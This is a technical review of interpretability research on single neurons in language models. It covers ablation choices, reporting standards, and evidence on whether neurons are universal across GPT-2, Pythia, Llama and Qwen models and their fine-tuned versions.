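One can think of a neuron's activation as the sum of a constant part, shared by questions of the same kind, and a part that varies between them. Setting the activation to zero removes both parts. Replacing it with an average over similar questions removes only the varying part, and copying a value from another question swaps in the wrong varying part. For the capital questions, nearly all of the activation was constant, so only setting it to zero had much effect. For the two-step questions, values from other questions did as much damage as zeros, so the varying part mattered.

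However, when Yavuz replaced the values of the neurons chosen for copying with their values from a different two-step question, the right answer typically lost 85% to 92% of its lead. The switch from "Scar" to "Simba" may therefore come partly from disrupting "Scar", which requires no information about Simba.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zero and mean ablation agreed much better. With EAP-IG, the average necessity of the neuron circuits was 0.49 under both. With RelP, it was 0.50 under zero ablation and 0.45 under mean ablation. How the researchers selected neurons probably explains much of this. Both attribution methods multiply a gradient by the difference between a neuron's activation on the prompt and on a contrasting prompt, so a neuron with a constant activation scores zero and can't enter the circuit. Yavuz selected the neurons for the capital questions by their effect when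 set to zero, which can include neurons with constant activations.

### What a claim about a neuron should report

Evidence that a neuron matters for a task should include results on wordings that weren't used to choose the neuron. New examples of the same template are not enough, because the agreement circuits in GPT-2 Small overlapped well within a group of templates but barely at all outside it. The new wordings should also differ from each other in structure, as word problems and code do. Passing this test still doesn't establish what the neuron contributes, since the nearly constant neurons for capital questions passed it easily.

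The report also needs control neurons that resemble the chosen ones. Random neurons from the same layers are the usual choice, but neurons chosen for a different task, with similar activations or attribution scores, are a stricter control.

Finally, researchers should report at least two ablations, one that removes the activation and one that replaces it with a value from a similar prompt. If both have an effect, researchers can test whether the neuron carries prompt-specific information by copying in a value that should lead to a particular different answer. They should also report the model's original lead for the right answer, because an ablation that reverses a lead of half a logit may have a much smaller effect than one that fails to reverse a lead of six.

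## Whether the same neurons appear in other models

Neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large promotes "an", but the neuron with the same number in another model is probably unrelated to that word. A neuron's number is only its position in a list. If neurons 892 and 893 exchanged their input weights, biases and output weights, the MLP block would add up the same terms in a different order, and its output would be the same for every text. As the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the units in a network with L hidden layers of n units each can be ordered in (n!)ᴸ ways without changing the network's output. In GPT-2 Small, a single MLP layer has 3,072! such orderings, a number with more than 9,000 digits.

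Training starts from random weights, so chance largely determines which neuron number ends up with which role. Balogh's tests in larger GPT-2 models were uninformative because they reused neuron numbers from GPT-2 Small. Neuron numbers also don't correspond between separately trained models that share a name. Gurnee and colleagues studied a replication of GPT-2 Medium, so their neuron 3594 in layer 4 is unrelated to neuron 3594 in layer 4 of OpenAI's GPT-2 Medium.

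A neuron in one model may still have a counterpart at a different index in another. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually gives a poor network, partly because it mixes unrelated neurons. *Model Merging* (2026) describes methods that reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging. The averaged network then often performs about as well as the originals, which suggests that the two networks' neurons correspond at least roughly.

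### What "the same neuron" can mean

Two neurons in different models could count as "the same" if they fire on the same text, have similar weights, or have the same role in their models' predictions.

Two neurons can match in one of these ways but not the others. Neuron 669 in Pythia 70M noticeably affected the model's predictions, but most of the model's German detectors did not, so neurons that fire on similar text can have different roles. Conversely, two entropy neurons could lower confidence in the same way while responding to different kinds of text.

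Weights are hard to compare directly between models because the residual stream has no special directions. Two models may represent German along different directions, so the dot product of the input weights of two neurons, one from each model, doesn't measure how similar the neurons are. Researchers can instead compare quantities that don't depend on the choice of directions, such as the cosine between a neuron's input and output weights, or its ranking of the vocabulary.

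### Models that differ only in their random seed

Gurnee and colleagues compared neuron activations across five GPT-2 Medium models trained on the same data but with different random seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile and calculated the correlation between each neuron in the first model and every neuron in the other four, nearly 39 billion correlations in all.

With so many candidates, even an unremarkable neuron will have a fairly good best match. The researchers therefore made a baseline by multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix. This approximately rotates the layer, so that it carries much the same information but each unit is an arbitrary mixture of neurons. Then

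excess correlation = average over the other four copies of (highest correlation with any neuron − highest correlation with any rotated unit)

If a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.8 and its best rotated match has 0.2, the excess is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they said no threshold is principled. Of the 98,304 neurons, 1,253 (1.3%) passed. The share was about the same in Pythia 160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

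The threshold is strict enough to exclude a neuron with a best match of 0.7 and a baseline of 0.3, although that neuron clearly has a similar one in the other copies. The result also covers only single neurons, and a feature that one neuron carries in one copy may be spread over several in another. But these copies were as alike as separately trained models can reasonably be, so models with different architectures or data would probably have even fewer close matches.

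Compared with other neurons in their layer, universal neurons typically have large weights and strongly negative biases. They are off most of the time and occasionally fire strongly, as one would expect of neurons that respond to one specific thing. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them and wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort them into families:

| Family | What activates the neuron | Where it is most common |
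|---|---|---|
| Unigram | A particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Previous token | The token before the current one, for example one with a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | No particular layers |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medical text or places in Canada | Not stated |

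Some unigram neurons respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. The researchers found such universal neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Many universal neurons also have near duplicates within the same model, so a neuron's best match in another copy may be one of several equally good candidates.

In the later layers, almost all universal neurons have output weights that raise or lower the logits of a recognisable set of tokens. Neurons that raise them become more common from about the middle of the model, and those that lower them become much more common at the very end. The pattern appeared in all five copies and in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Because it is a statistical trend, it helps predict what kinds of neurons a new model will have near its end, but not what any particular neuron does.

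Matching neurons across models by when they fire can mislead. A neuron that suppresses years fires far more often when the next token is a year. A neuron that promotes years may well fire in the same places, so the two could correlate strongly despite having opposite effects.

### When universal neurons appear in training

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) follows these neurons through training in five copies of GPT-2 Small. It uses 5 million tokens and checkpoints at 25%, 50% and 75% of training. The table gives the share of neurons that counted as universal at each checkpoint.

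| Share of training completed | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 75% | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

So most of the final number were already present a quarter of the way through training. The study has no earlier checkpoint, so it can't show when they first appeared. The percentages aren't directly comparable with the 4.2% that Gurnee and colleagues found, because Nandan and colleagues required a match in only one other copy at a time. A neuron with an excess correlation of 0.9 in one copy and 0.2 in the other three would count as universal for that pair, but its average of 0.375 would fail Gurnee and colleagues' test.

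More than 80% of the universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints. The share was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the middle ones. Some neurons may have lost their universal status without changing much in what they do. At the first checkpoint, 58% of the neurons above the 0.5 threshold were below 0.6, so a small drop in correlation could have disqualified many of them.

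The ablation results are harder to interpret. Nandan and colleagues report that zeroing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the non-universal ones changed them very little. Read literally, this means they zeroed about 95% of GPT-2 Small's neurons with little effect, which is hard to believe because Balogh found that removing just the last MLP block made the model's predictions clearly worse. Nandan and colleagues probably zeroed a much smaller sample of the non-universal neurons, but they don't give its size or explain how they chose it.

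They also compared the two groups within each layer, and the universal neurons again had larger effects, especially in the first layer. Differences between layers therefore can't explain the whole result, but differences in group size still could. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights, so removing one may do more damage because it writes a longer vector. A fairer control would use the same number of non-universal neurons from the same layer, with output vectors of similar length.

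### Matching neurons across model families

Different model families usually split text into different tokens, which makes their activations harder to line up. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) handle this by dividing the text only where both models have a token boundary. If "Melbourne" is one token in the first model but two in the second, "Mel" and "bourne", they average the second model's two activations and compare the average with the first model's activation.

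They matched neurons between pretrained models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with up to about 30 billion parameters. Two neurons counted as a match if each was the other's most highly correlated neuron in the opposite model. The researchers call these Rosetta neurons. Their number followed

number of matches ≈ c × Nᵅ

where N is the average number of neurons in the two models, c is a constant, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an α of 0.6, models with ten times as many neurons would have four times as many matches, so the matched share would fall to 40% of what it was.

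Chance doesn't explain the matches, because only about 20 to 100 remained when the researchers shuffled the text positions in one model. But the rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can match even if they are only moderately similar. That makes it looser than requiring an excess correlation above 0.5, though it is stricter in allowing each neuron only one partner. For gated models such as Qwen2.5, the rule could also miss counterparts, because the sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary and the opposite choice would turn a correlation of 1 into −1.

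Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share through superposition. In their mathematical model, a network gives each of the most useful features its own neuron and mixes the rest in ways that differ between networks. As networks grow, more features get their own neuron, but the number of mixed features grows faster. This may partly explain why GPT-2 Medium had a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 Small. Size can't be the only reason, because Pythia 160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 Small but a share close to GPT-2 Medium's.

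The mathematical model also predicts that matched neurons will become more specific as language models grow. In Pythia, the kurtosis of their vocabulary projections rose with model size, while that of unmatched neurons stayed near zero. In Pythia 6.9B, using one matched neuron's activation to pick JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages gave an F1 score of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also fired on JavaScript scored 0.09, compared with 0.06 for random selection. This test compares only two chosen neurons and measures only what they detect. The matching also uses only activations, so it doesn't establish that the paired neurons affect predictions in the same way.

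### Fine-tuned versions of the same model

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so neurons with the same number in the two models can be meaningfully compared. In *Flash Interpretability*, Davies (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B by projecting each neuron's linear-input weights onto the vocabulary. The top token was the same for 75.4% of neurons. This measure is rough because a tiny change in weights can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, and a neuron can keep its top token while its gate or output weights change.

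Davies also steered one neuron, number 1442 in layer 26, in both the base model and its chat version. In the base model, fixing the neuron at large positive values raised the probability of "dog" after "My favourite animal is" to over 0.9, and large negative values lowered it to zero. In the chat version, fixing it at 145 made the model talk about dogs whenever Davies asked for its favourite animal. The neuron at the same position therefore had the same role in both models, at least at these extreme activations.

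In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied neurons whose activity predicts that a model's answer is false. For each of six chat models, they trained a classifier that selected fewer than 0.1% of the neurons, then applied it unchanged to the model's base version. The classifier distinguished false answers from true ones better than chance in every base model. In most models, fine-tuning had also changed the selected neurons' weights less than average.

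Better-than-chance prediction is weak evidence that these particular neurons carried over. In the chat models, classifiers using random neurons were right 56% to 68% of the time on the main set of questions, where guessing would give 50%. Gao and colleagues compared the base-model results only with guessing. The Mistral models scored above 86% on these questions, which is more convincing. However, the test measured only prediction, so it doesn't show how the neurons affect the base models' answers, if they do.

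Other evidence suggests larger changes. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) reports that the set of neurons responding to a given instruction changed significantly after fine-tuning, and that new ones appeared. The choice of text may explain some of the disagreement. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B had similar activations on web text, but that their later layers differed on instructions. A neuron that responds to dogs may therefore change less during fine-tuning than one involved in following requests.

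A new random seed matters much less if training starts from the same base model. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) used adapters, small sets of weights added to a model to adjust it for a task. Neurons that controlled behaviour with one adapter still did so after the researchers retrained the adapter with a different seed.

Models with different purposes can also use many of the same neurons because they share ancestry. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) selected neurons important for reasoning in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles images, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Of all the neurons selected in either model, 74.5% were selected in both. Much of this overlap may come from the Qwen2.5 language models that both build on.

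### What carried over in each case

In the table, "role" means that researchers found neurons with a similar function in another model, whatever their numbers.

| Case | Models tested | What carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons as key-value memories | A Wikipedia model and GPT-2 | Trend: many output vectors favour related words |
| Neurons for single facts | BERT, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL | Nothing clear |
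| The "an" neuron, 892 | GPT-2 Large; similar neurons for other tokens in smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models | Role, in the general sense of promoting one token |
| Entropy neuron 2378 | GPT-2 Small; similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Llama, Pythia, Phi, Gemma and Mistral models | Role, with varying strength; index mostly kept between base and chat models |
| Neuron 3594, which turns down an attention head | One copy of GPT-2 Medium; a candidate in OLMo-7B from weights alone | Nothing confirmed |
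| German-context neuron 669 | Pythia 70M | Not tested elsewhere |
| Neuron 2123, which signals a correction | GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large | Index did not carry over; no proper test of the role |
| Gated neurons | OLMo-7B in detail; weights of 12 models | Trend: classes change with depth, with exceptions |
| Capital neuron 8079 | Llama 3.1 8B; groups of neurons in Qwen3 32B | Role, partly, for a group but not for one neuron |

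The evidence for a shared role across models is strongest for entropy neurons, perhaps because their unusual output weights make them easy to look for in a new model. A role such as "turns down head 0 in layer 5" is harder to look for because heads within a layer, like neurons, are numbered arbitrarily.

The five copies of GPT-2 Medium would still allow a direct test of whether neuron 3594 has a counterpart in other models. One could find the neuron in each of the other copies that fires most like it, then use path ablation to see whether that neuron turns down any head in the following layers. If it did, one could then compare what that head and head 0 do. If it didn't, another neuron might have the same role but fire on different text, so one would also need to test the neuron-head pairs whose weights suggest a strong effect.
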